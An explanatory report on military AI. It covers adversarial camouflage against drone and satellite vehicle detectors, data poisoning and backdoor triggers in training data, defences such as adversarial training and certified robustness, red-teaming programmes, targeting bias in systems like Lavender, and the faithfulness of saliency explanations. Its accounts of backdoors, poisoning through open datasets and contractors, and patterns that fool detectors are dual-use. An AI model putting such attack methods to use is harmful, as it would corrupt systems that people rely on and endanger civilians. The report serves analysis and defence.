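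Patterns designed to fool an object detector had no effect when Hartnett and colleagues tested them in the Californian desert. The researchers fixed patterns about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a pattern worked. The patterns did work when added to images digitally, even to frames from the same desert. On one set of aerial images, the larger pattern lowered a detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 0.27.

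Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the cause. One pattern, designed on satellite images, would have covered 48 metres of ground at its original scale, 40 times the width of the printed version. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern by about a tenth removed its effect. But they used only one attack method, and for all but one pattern they left out the step that prepares a pattern for changes in size and angle. Du and colleagues had included that step and matched the pattern to the scene. The desert test is therefore good evidence that the attack is fragile, but weaker evidence about what a well-prepared attacker could do.

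How well a pattern hides a vehicle also depends on the viewing angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several patterns that cover a car, in simulation and against a known detector. With one earlier pattern, FCA, the detector's average precision was 93 percent from ground level and 11 percent from 45 degrees above, compared with 98 and 85 percent for the unpainted car. A pattern that hides a vehicle from a drone may therefore do almost nothing against a camera on the ground.

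Evidence is mixed on how well attacks work against models unknown to the attacker. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage reduced average precision by at least 47 percent on detectors it was not designed against, though its physical test used images projected onto small model vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) found that existing attacks become much less effective when the unknown model is unlike the one used to develop them.

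### Decoys and tarpaulins

Armies have hidden vehicles under nets and built dummy ones since long before neural networks existed. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a designed pattern is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as these methods, which are cheap and need no knowledge of the model. They did not test designed patterns against nets or dummies, but the random-pattern results support their argument, since covering a roof with a random pattern had much of the effect of a designed one. Maven's models in Ukraine couldn't tell a working tank from one without its turret, so a wreck could presumably have served as a decoy too.

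A net also hides a vehicle from people, whereas a strange pattern may attract their attention. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes patterns for soldiers' clothing, says that people easily notice existing adversarial camouflage. Many military vehicles and drones also carry more than one kind of sensor. A pattern that works through colour may not hide an engine's heat from a thermal camera, although a cheap decoy without a heat source may also fail to fool one.

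### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something useful to the attacker. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and ordinary tests may catch it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a mark on a roof, and then gives the label the attacker wants. Its test score stays high because the test images don't contain the mark. The National Academies call testing for every possible trigger intractable, and note that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, so checking the labels won't necessarily reveal it.

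Military developers are vulnerable partly because they use open data. Hartnett and colleagues trained one of their detectors on xView, a collection of satellite images that a Pentagon innovation unit and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released for a public competition. The National Academies warn that tampering with open datasets is hard to detect. Even if nobody has tampered with a dataset, studying it can help an enemy work out where a model trained on it will fail.

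Adversaries can also attack through outside suppliers. Maven depends on companies for both models and labels, so an attacker could target a contractor's staff or servers instead of the Pentagon's. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise leading AI companies' systems. It recommends separate teams for infrastructure and for models, because specialists in network intrusion seldom understand attacks on machine learning, and machine-learning specialists seldom have the skills of a state intelligence service.

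An enemy may be able to corrupt training data without breaking into any system, because it controls much of what the cameras see. Retraining on pictures of the Russian column near Kyiv helped Maven recover, but a force that expects its opponent to retrain can paint or arrange its vehicles so that the next version learns the wrong associations. The National Academies call this an inherent trade-off in retraining on operational data, since faster updates reduce the harm from distribution shift but leave less time to check the new images. Records of where data came from help, as do strict limits on who can alter them. The National Academies also suggest that testers plant a backdoor to see whether the system's monitoring detects it.

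### What the defences cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against altered inputs. During training, the program searches for a change to each example that increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed version. The search slows training, and the model is often less accurate on unaltered images.

An invented case shows why. Suppose a vehicle's outline identifies it 90 percent of the time, and outline and surface texture together 95 percent. The enemy can repaint the texture but can't alter the outline. Adversarial training pushes the model to ignore texture, so it scores 90 percent whether or not anyone attacks. An ordinary model scores 95 percent on untouched vehicles and, say, 40 percent on repainted ones. If the enemy repaints a share $q$ of its vehicles, the ordinary model is better only while

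$$95(1-q) + 40q > 90$$

which means $q$ below about 9 percent, or one vehicle in eleven. In practice nobody knows $q$ in advance, and the accuracy figures are uncertain too. The National Academies found that performance often goes down as robustness improves, and that researchers don't understand the size of the trade-off even on standard benchmarks. They recommended that the Air Force pay for research to measure it.

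Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of change used in training. The National Academies concluded that such defences are not effective against novel attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each one, which is a reason to distrust developers' own tests.

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change in $\Delta$ can alter the output. One method for patches classifies an image many times, each time from a single narrow strip, and takes a vote. For an image 200 pixels wide, with a 20-pixel strip starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge, this gives 200 votes. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most $30 + 20 - 1 = 49$ strips. If "launcher" beats "truck" by 160 votes to 40, switching 49 votes would still leave "launcher" ahead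 by 111 to 89. No patch of that width can therefore change the label, whatever its design.

Each vote uses only a sliver of the vehicle, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the software has to classify 200 strips instead of one image. The National Academies cite newer network designs that reduce both problems considerably. The guarantee still doesn't cover a wider patch, a tarpaulin or a decoy. It also means only that the label will stay the same, so a milk tanker that the model already mistakes for a launcher will still be labelled a launcher.

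DARPA announced its GARD programme in 2019 to develop defences against a broad range of attacks, rather than single ones. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme produced a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of photographs of physical patches, and training material. As the programme was winding down, a senior DARPA official said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Neither source gives a figure for how much protection those defences provide. GARD clearly made defences easier to test, but it is much less clear that it found any that hold up against a broad range of attacks.

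### Does it matter in combat?

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were not a major threat to overhead detection, at least with the methods of 2022. The National Academies lent some support to this view in 2023, finding that published research mostly assumes unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the Air Force protects its systems properly. Ordinary hacking may be the larger risk, so the Academies recommended extending "zero trust" security, which repeatedly verifies every user, device and data source, to all of the Air Force's AI systems.

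But secrecy protects a model less than it seems to. According to the same National Academies chapter, an attack developed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. Developers often start from public networks, and an enemy who guesses the right one has a close substitute to practise on. An enemy might also recover a crashed drone with the software on board. The chapter suggests considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would presumably hold back until war so that nobody could study them beforehand.

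An army also has far more reason to persist than a research team with one Jeep. It can try different covers for months and watch which vehicles survive, slowly searching for the cover that works best against the detector without access to the model. This feedback is noisy, since a vehicle may survive because the detector missed it or because no aircraft was nearby, but a failed attempt costs little more than the paint.

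Human checking is a limited safeguard against these attacks. An analyst who looks at an oddly painted roof will probably notice it, but analysts using Maven mainly check the boxes the software has drawn. If a pattern hides an object from the software, there is no box to check. Analysts can at least see and reject a false box. The National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

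On present evidence, printed patterns look like a modest threat to a force that keeps its models secret and uses several sensors. An enemy who combines cheap camouflage, decoys and tampered data, and keeps adjusting them, is a broader threat that is much harder to dismiss, and nobody has published a realistic test of it. DARPA's *SABER* programme, GARD's successor, aims to provide one. In describing the programme, DARPA says that attacks have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

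SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work focused too heavily on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The team will have to consider several sensors at once, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about the target system, to measure how much access matters. That measurement bears directly on the dispute, but DARPA's public material so far describes plans, not results. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced its two-year contract, which includes field tests, only in May 2026.

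## Where does bias enter, and whom does it harm?

A system's errors can fall on particular people even when no enemy has interfered with it. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe two ways this leads to harm. The software may mistake civilians for threats, which can put them on a target list. Or it may fail to detect civilians, so the commander doesn't count them when weighing the expected civilian harm against the military gain.

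Bruun and Bo's essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog accompanies a longer study, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. The study draws on the research literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases, so its military examples are mostly hypothetical. Armed forces don't normally publish error rates by sex, ethnicity or disability. Researchers therefore know much more about how bias arises than about how large it is in military systems.

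### Statistical bias and prejudice

Statistical bias can exist without prejudice, as with the self-driving car trained in London. A dataset can also be accurate and still pass on a prejudice, meaning an attitude or practice that treats a group worse without good reason. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a correct record of where an army has struck armed cells. If the army watched some communities more closely than others, it found more targets there, so the record shows more strikes in those communities.

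Bias can enter military AI through an army's presumption that adult men are fighters. The presumption is older than AI, and Blanchard and Bruun cite Sarah Shoker's 2021 book on "military-age males" in drone warfare. It wrongly infers that most men are fighters from the fact that most fighters are men. Suppose a population of one million contains 10,000 fighters, all of them among its 250,000 adult men. A random person has a 1 percent chance of being a fighter, and a random man has a 4 percent chance. Sex is therefore real evidence, but 24 in 25 men are still civilians. If officers routinely record dead men as fighters, software trained on those records will learn a figure much higher than 4 percent, and nothing in the training process will correct it.

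A system can still be biased after sex and ethnicity are deleted from its data, because other details, such as an address or a pattern of phone use, can reveal much the same information. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI can reproduce stereotypes from patterns that its developers are unlikely to notice.

### From the sample to the strike record

Bias can enter through the data developers collect. According to SIPRI, the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones because media reports are skewed, and software trained on them may be more likely to identify black people as threats. Missing data can also cause bias. Software trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs may not detect them, and software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are nearby may miss people without phones. If a tool for predicting a weapon's effects uses the male body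 as the standard, its estimates may be wrong for women. Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a UNIDIR report that Blanchard and Bruun draw on, looks for gender bias in algorithms and decision-making as well as in data collection, so better data would fix only part of the problem.

The later steps are easiest to see in Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the system based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military rejects central parts of the account.

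Bias can enter when people label the collected data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The people labelled this way included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose job is rescue and firefighting. A model trained on such labels will learn to flag people who communicate like rescue workers. If testers use the same labels, they will count every rescue worker it flags as a success, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

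Labels may also exist for only one side. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a few confirmed militants and a large population about whom they know nothing for certain, and the program learns what distinguishes the confirmed cases from everyone else. For a person with characteristics $x$, it estimates

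$$\Pr(\text{known fighter} \mid x) = c \cdot \Pr(\text{fighter} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the share of all fighters whom intelligence has already identified. If $c$ is one in ten, even a person who is certain to be a fighter gets an estimate of only 0.1. The ranking is still right, but converting it into a probability means dividing by $c$, and nobody knows $c$ without knowing how many fighters remain unidentified. The equation also assumes that intelligence was equally likely to identify any fighter. If it mostly found fighters in closely watched neighbourhoods, $c$ varies with $x$, and the program partly ranks people by how much they resemble those whom the army was already watching.

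No sensor measures whether somebody is a fighter, so developers choose signs that stand in for it, called proxies. Bruun and Bo suggest the example of prepaid phone cards, which fighters may use but many migrant workers also use. Men moving in a group with rifles may be fighters, but they may also be hunting or celebrating. Abraham describes a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists signs that a "target machine" could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book doesn't name Lavender, so these may not be the signs Lavender used. Signs like these can quickly become unreliable in a war, because people lose their phones or lend them to relatives, and those who flee the bombing change address. The signs then describe refugees as well as militants.

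Someone then sets the score threshold for choosing targets. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that his unit was under constant pressure to find more targets and, on days when it had none, attacked people with lower scores. At times a broader definition of "Hamas operative" brought in police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering the threshold adds errors, and these fall on the civilians whose ordinary lives most resemble the proxies.

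The population can also change while the software stays the same. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities rises from around 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during conflict. Suppose a system for detecting civilians finds 90 percent of people without disabilities and 60 percent of people with them. Its average falls only from 85 to 81 percent, which a tester might overlook, but the number of disabled people it misses almost doubles. (Target records age too, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence on the strike in Minab points to outdated intelligence.)

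Finally, strikes and surveillance produce the data used to train the next model. Suppose two districts have 100 fighters each, and an army flies 80 percent of its drones over the first and the rest over the second. If each drone finds fighters at the same rate, the army might identify 40 in the first district and 10 in the second. A model trained on these results would rate the first district four times as dangerous, and planners who follow it would again send 80 percent of the drones there. The next round of data would seem to confirm the model, and collecting more data this way would not show that the districts have the same number of fighters.

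False records of who died would make the loop worse. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. There is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on those records. If someone did, each wrongly recorded death would become another training example of a fighter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision support can amplify existing discrimination in ways that are often hard to detect, and this kind of loop is one reason why.

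### Why equal treatment has more than one meaning

An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. In an invented example, a system searches two groups of the same size with the same number of fighters. Prepaid phones might be common among civilians in group B and rare in group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fighters | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
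| Fighters flagged (90% recall) | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Civilians flagged | 2,475 | 7,425 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 65% | 38% | 48% |

A supplier could truthfully report 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. But a civilian in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, and most of the people flagged in group B are civilians.

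Here the groups contain equal shares of fighters, so a better system could in principle treat them alike by every measure. That stops being possible when the shares, called base rates, differ. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = r \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

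If two groups have the same recall and precision but different values of $\pi$, the equation implies that their false-positive rates differ. This is true of any system that sometimes flags innocent people, however good its data. Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relation in 2017, in work on the scores that US courts use to predict reoffending.

Suppose group A has 5,000 fighters and group B only 1,000, and the system has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate in both. Precision is 48 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B. To raise group B's precision to 48 percent without lowering recall, engineers would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.2 percent. A civilian in group A would then be five times as likely to be flagged as a civilian in group B, only because group A has more fighters.

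So somebody has to decide which measure should be equal. Equal false-positive rates matter more for deciding what risk a system may impose on civilians, since a person's risk shouldn't depend on what their neighbours do. Precision matters more to an officer deciding how much checking a flag needs, and at 15 percent precision a flag is little more than a reason to start looking. Equality by either measure doesn't make a system acceptable, because the system could be equally bad for everyone.

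### Lavender and the 10 percent

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the system. They judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the army believed there were no women in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

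The Israeli military denied that it used AI to incriminate people or that a kill list existed. It called such systems "auxiliary tools" and said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out the opposing accounts, including the military's position that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

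The testimony of six officers with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but the officers are anonymous, and some of their claims are better supported than others. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000, while only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. The two sides may also be partly describing different things, since the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did in the first weeks. Later publications add little independent confirmation. Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock conclude in a paper that the use of Lavender violated international law, but Rehak says that what is known about the system's data comes from journalists' investigations.

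The "10 percent error rate" for Lavender measured precision. The staff sampled people the system had already selected and found that about one in ten had been wrongly selected by their standard. A 10 percent false-positive rate would have meant wrongly selecting a tenth of all civilians in Gaza, or more than 200,000 people. Ten percent of the 37,000 people selected is 3,700, which is roughly 0.16 percent of the civilian population. A supplier could therefore describe the same 3,700 errors as a 0.16 percent false-positive rate, which sounds far better.

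Even 3,700 is not a reliable count. A random sample of 400 would put the error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, but a bigger problem is that the threshold changed after the check. In an invented example, 20,000 people are above the original threshold, 10 percent of them wrongly identified, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 more, 40 percent of them wrongly identified. The list would then contain 8,800 errors, or nearly a quarter of the total.

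The figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, and the law doesn't make everyone who works for a Hamas-run ministry a lawful target. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted the rescue workers as correct identifications too. They also apparently checked identities, not who was holding the phone when a bomb fell. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

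The 10 percent also does not measure the share of civilians among the dead. Two sources said that the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. A strike on a correctly identified militant at home could kill his whole family without adding to the error rate. Abraham also reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, which is Bruun and Bo's other route to harm. The sample gives no information about militants Lavender missed, or whether its errors fell more heavily on particular neighbourhoods or occupations.

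Checking only for sex made the presumption about men part of the procedure. The check could remove women whom the software had selected by mistake, which improves precision, but it couldn't remove civilian men. One source said that some minors had been marked as well. B. defended relying on the system by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger can bias people badly, and a consistent score might do better if its labels were sound. But B.'s own account of police officers and rescue workers on the list suggests that the labels were not sound.

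### Country bias in the advice of language models

Language models learn from text full of opinions about countries, rather than from target lists. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a CSIS study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. All the models showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

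A likely explanation is that the models learned from history and commentary in which the United States intervenes abroad more often than China does. That may describe the past fairly, but an American planner who asks what to do gets a prediction of what Americans usually do, presented as advice. The study used short scenarios, and newer models have since replaced all the 2024 models it tested, so its rankings don't apply to what armed forces use today.

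Telling a model to be neutral may do little to reduce its bias. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of disputed historical events along with conflicting national accounts from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. This is indirect evidence about military advice, because the models were judging history rather than recommending strikes.

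Bias is harder to define here than in target recognition, because there is often no correct answer. A model that recommends more caution to one country may be biased, or it may be responding to real differences in alliances and forces. Testers can swap the countries' names and keep the rest of the scenario fixed, but a real country's name carries relevant information. The Pentagon's 2026 demand for "model objectivity" has the same difficulty, since anyone writing a benchmark for it must first decide which differences in advice are justified. For a system like Maven, a more useful test might be whether a model's ranking of targets changes when only the ethnicity or religion of the people nearby changes, since it usually shouldn't.

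### Doesn't targeting have to discriminate?

Some people object that critics of bias misunderstand the purpose of targeting, because an army has to treat enemy fighters differently from everyone else. The Pentagon's advisers also wrote that not all bias is bad. The law partly supports this view. SIPRI notes that international humanitarian law requires distinctions between combatants and civilians or, in wars where the enemy has no formal combatant status, distinctions based on what people do.

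But a system can discriminate between fighters and civilians without discriminating among civilians. The condition is

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{civilian, group A}) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{civilian, group B})$$

which allows the software to flag every fighter it can find, and to flag more people in a group that has more fighters. So the objection justifies a bias towards fighters, but not a higher error rate for civilians who happen to speak a certain dialect.

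In the example of the 10,000 fighters, leaving out sex would discard real information and probably put more women on the list, but using it would shift the whole risk of error onto men. SIPRI found experts divided over whether sex, age or ethnicity may count as evidence at all. Some argue that the law requires an individual assessment in context, which general profiles can't provide, and others that it leaves armies wide discretion over profiles. Humanitarian law also prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning arbitrary discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits. That rule clearly covers people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but whether it covers targeting is unsettled.

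Armies' discretion has limits. According to SIPRI, a criterion that is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors may violate the law. A commander can breach the duty to take precautions through negligence, without intending the harm. Subgroup testing therefore matters legally, because an army that has measured a threefold difference between groups can hardly call the resulting errors unforeseeable.

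### What reduces bias, and at what cost

The most direct remedy for bias, as for brittleness, is to collect data that match the place of use. When the data are about people, this requires more surveillance of the population the data should protect, which Bruun and Bo call a major drawback. For example, if the training data include a family's unusual dialect, somebody has recorded that family's calls. Developers also may not know the place of use in advance, since many military systems start from foundation models that private companies trained for general use.

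Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. If a group is 20 percent of the population but 5 percent of the training examples, engineers multiply the error on each of its examples by 4, and on the others by 0.84, so that mistakes about the small group affect training more. But if the group has only 50 pictures, reweighting adds no new ones, and the model may learn their accidental details. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. If someone labelled a rescue worker as an operative, giving that example more weight increases the mistake's effect on the model.

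Engineers could instead set a higher threshold for the group with more false positives. In group B of the first example, this might cut the false-positive rate from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and recall from 90 to, say, 75 percent. The system would flag 4,950 fewer civilians and miss 750 more fighters. It would also need data on which group each person belongs to, and an army may be reluctant to build software that treats people differently by ethnicity, even to protect them.

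Reporting results separately for each group doesn't change the model, but it is necessary for choosing among these remedies. It also requires large samples. If a test includes 10,000 civilians and 1 percent of them belong to a minority, it covers 100 people from that minority. If the true false-positive rate for them is 1.5 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that the test records no false positives among them. Testers therefore have to sample small groups deliberately, and the task grows quickly when they examine combinations such as elderly men who speak a minority language.

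A bias bounty pays outsiders to find biased behaviour in a system. The Pentagon's AI office ran its first in early 2024, on an openly available chatbot. In January 2025 it reported a related exercise on military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Outsiders can find problems that developers didn't think to test for. But participants look where they expect failures, so the number they find doesn't show how often the system fails. Secrecy also makes a public bounty on a targeting system unlikely, even though people in the country under attack may be best placed to notice that a "suspicious gathering" is a wedding.

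Armies can also restrict where they use a system. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC has gone further since 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such limits work even when nobody has found the bias, because they remove the judgements about human behaviour in which bias does most harm. They help less with decision-support systems like Lavender, whose purpose is to assess people. For those, SIPRI recommends several layers of verification against other sources, enough time to carry them out, and training for the staff who do so. It leaves open whether also looking for bias would overburden users in a fast operation.

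## Do explanations help operators catch errors?

SIPRI's safeguards against bias depend heavily on people who verify the software's output, and those people might catch more errors if they knew why the software had produced it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval alone might not ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

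### Who needs an explanation

| Person | Time available | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds to minutes | Should I accept this box? |
| Commander | Minutes to days | How far can I rely on this system in this operation? |
| Lawyer | Minutes to days | What evidence makes this a lawful target? |
| Developer | Weeks | What has the model learned, and what needs fixing? |
| Investigator | Months | What led to this particular strike? |

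An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. A developer can compare thousands of heat maps of important pixels and notice that the model keeps relying on the grass, but an operator sees one map for a few seconds. A lawyer wants evidence about the vehicle and the people near it, which the heat maps don't provide.

Opacity can also depend on the user. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if the person using it can't understand it but somebody with enough skill and time could, and opaque in principle if nobody can. They argue that nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

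### Five ways to explain one box

Suppose a detector has drawn a box around a milk tanker on a dirt track and labelled it "launcher, 0.84", from raw scores of 3 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. (The figures in this example are invented.)

A saliency map colours the pixels that mattered most to the score. In the simplest version, the software calculates the gradient of the launcher score with respect to each pixel $x_i$:

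$$E_i = \frac{\partial z_{\text{launcher}}}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels, so the map is ready almost at once. If the pixels along the tanker's cylindrical tank have the largest gradients, the map highlights the tank. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If dimming the tank slightly doesn't affect the score, the map won't highlight it, even though removing the tank might change the label. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients with respect to the patterns that the network's last layers have detected, and produces a coarser map.

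Shapley values, which Li and colleagues used to measure the influence of radar clutter, divide the score among parts of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for part $i$ out of a set $N$ of $d$ parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the launcher score when only the parts in $S$ are visible, minus the score when everything is hidden. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$ if the software reveals the parts in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a part adds to the score when it appears.

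In this example, the parts are the tank, the cab and the track. The tank alone scores 1, the tank and track together score 3, the track scores nothing without the tank, and the cab never adds anything. If the tank appears before the track, the tank adds 1 and the track adds 2. If the track appears first, it adds nothing and the tank then adds 3. Both orders are equally likely, so averaging them gives the tank 2 points, the track 1 and the cab 0, which add up to the full score of 3. The analyst learns that a third of the launcher score depends on the ground.

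An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of parts, which means about a million runs of the model for 20 parts. Software usually samples random orders instead, which introduces some error. The result also depends on what replaces a hidden part. If the software compares the picture with one of the same track without a vehicle, the track is in both pictures and gets no credit, so the tank gets all 3 points. Both answers are correct for their comparisons, but an operator looking at the colours wouldn't know which comparison the software used.

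A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the label. The software searches for the image $x'$ closest to $x$ in which another class beats "launcher":

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{k \neq \text{launcher}} z_k(x') > z_{\text{launcher}}(x')$$

It would help an analyst to learn that the model would have chosen "truck" if the filling hatches on top of the tank had been visible, because the analyst could then look for them. But an unrestricted search for changes that would alter the model's output is the same search that an attacker runs to make an adversarial example, and it tends to return faint speckle that means nothing to a person. Developers can restrict the search to realistic changes, usually with a second model that draws the altered vehicle, but that model may represent milk tankers no better than the detector does.

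Software can also retrieve similar training examples. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers just before it computes the final scores, and the software finds the training images with the closest lists. If the nearest five are all launchers on dirt tracks, the analyst has good reason to suspect that the model was never trained on tankers. People grasp these explanations quickly. But closeness doesn't prove that those images shaped the decision, and the analyst may not be cleared to see them.

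The remaining option is to build a model that people can read. It might give 1 point for a length over 12 metres, 1 for four or more axles and 3 for a launch tube, and label anything with 4 or more points a launcher. An analyst who sees 3 points for "launch tube" can check the picture and see that the object is actually a milk tank. The points accurately explain the final step because the model decides by adding them up. However, a neural network would still have to find the tube in the image, and that network would be as opaque as before.

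### Does the explanation match the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps are faithful by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change a great deal.

Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network. Maps made by guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients along the way, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomising, but the positive and negative values were scrambled.

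Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar pictures. So an analyst who sees a vehicle neatly outlined in colour could be seeing only the edges in the image, not what the network used to identify it.

*Sanity Checks* may have judged guided backpropagation too harshly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed. The 2021 paper accepts that a map must depend on the model, but attributes some of the earlier failures to the choice of task. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, so a convincing map of a lone vehicle on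 an empty road is weak evidence.

Deletion tests check more directly whether the highlighted parts matter. The software hides parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order. Confidence should recover quickly if the map is good.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied both tests to seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. When they removed patches from the network's calculations, average confidence over the deletion test was 0.51 for patches in random order and 0.34 for the two best methods, so those methods' maps had found patches that mattered to the network. When they painted the patches black instead, the best method scored 0.346, only slightly lower than the random order's 0.355. The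 likely reason is distribution shift. The network had never seen scans with black squares, and its confidence fell regardless of where the squares were.

A supplier's faithfulness score therefore means little without the details of the test. Looking at the maps can't replace such a test, because all the methods designed to explain a particular class highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, even though their scores varied considerably. These results come from one medical network that classified only 57 percent of its test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods can't be assumed to hold for drone video. But scores probably depend on the test design in other settings too.

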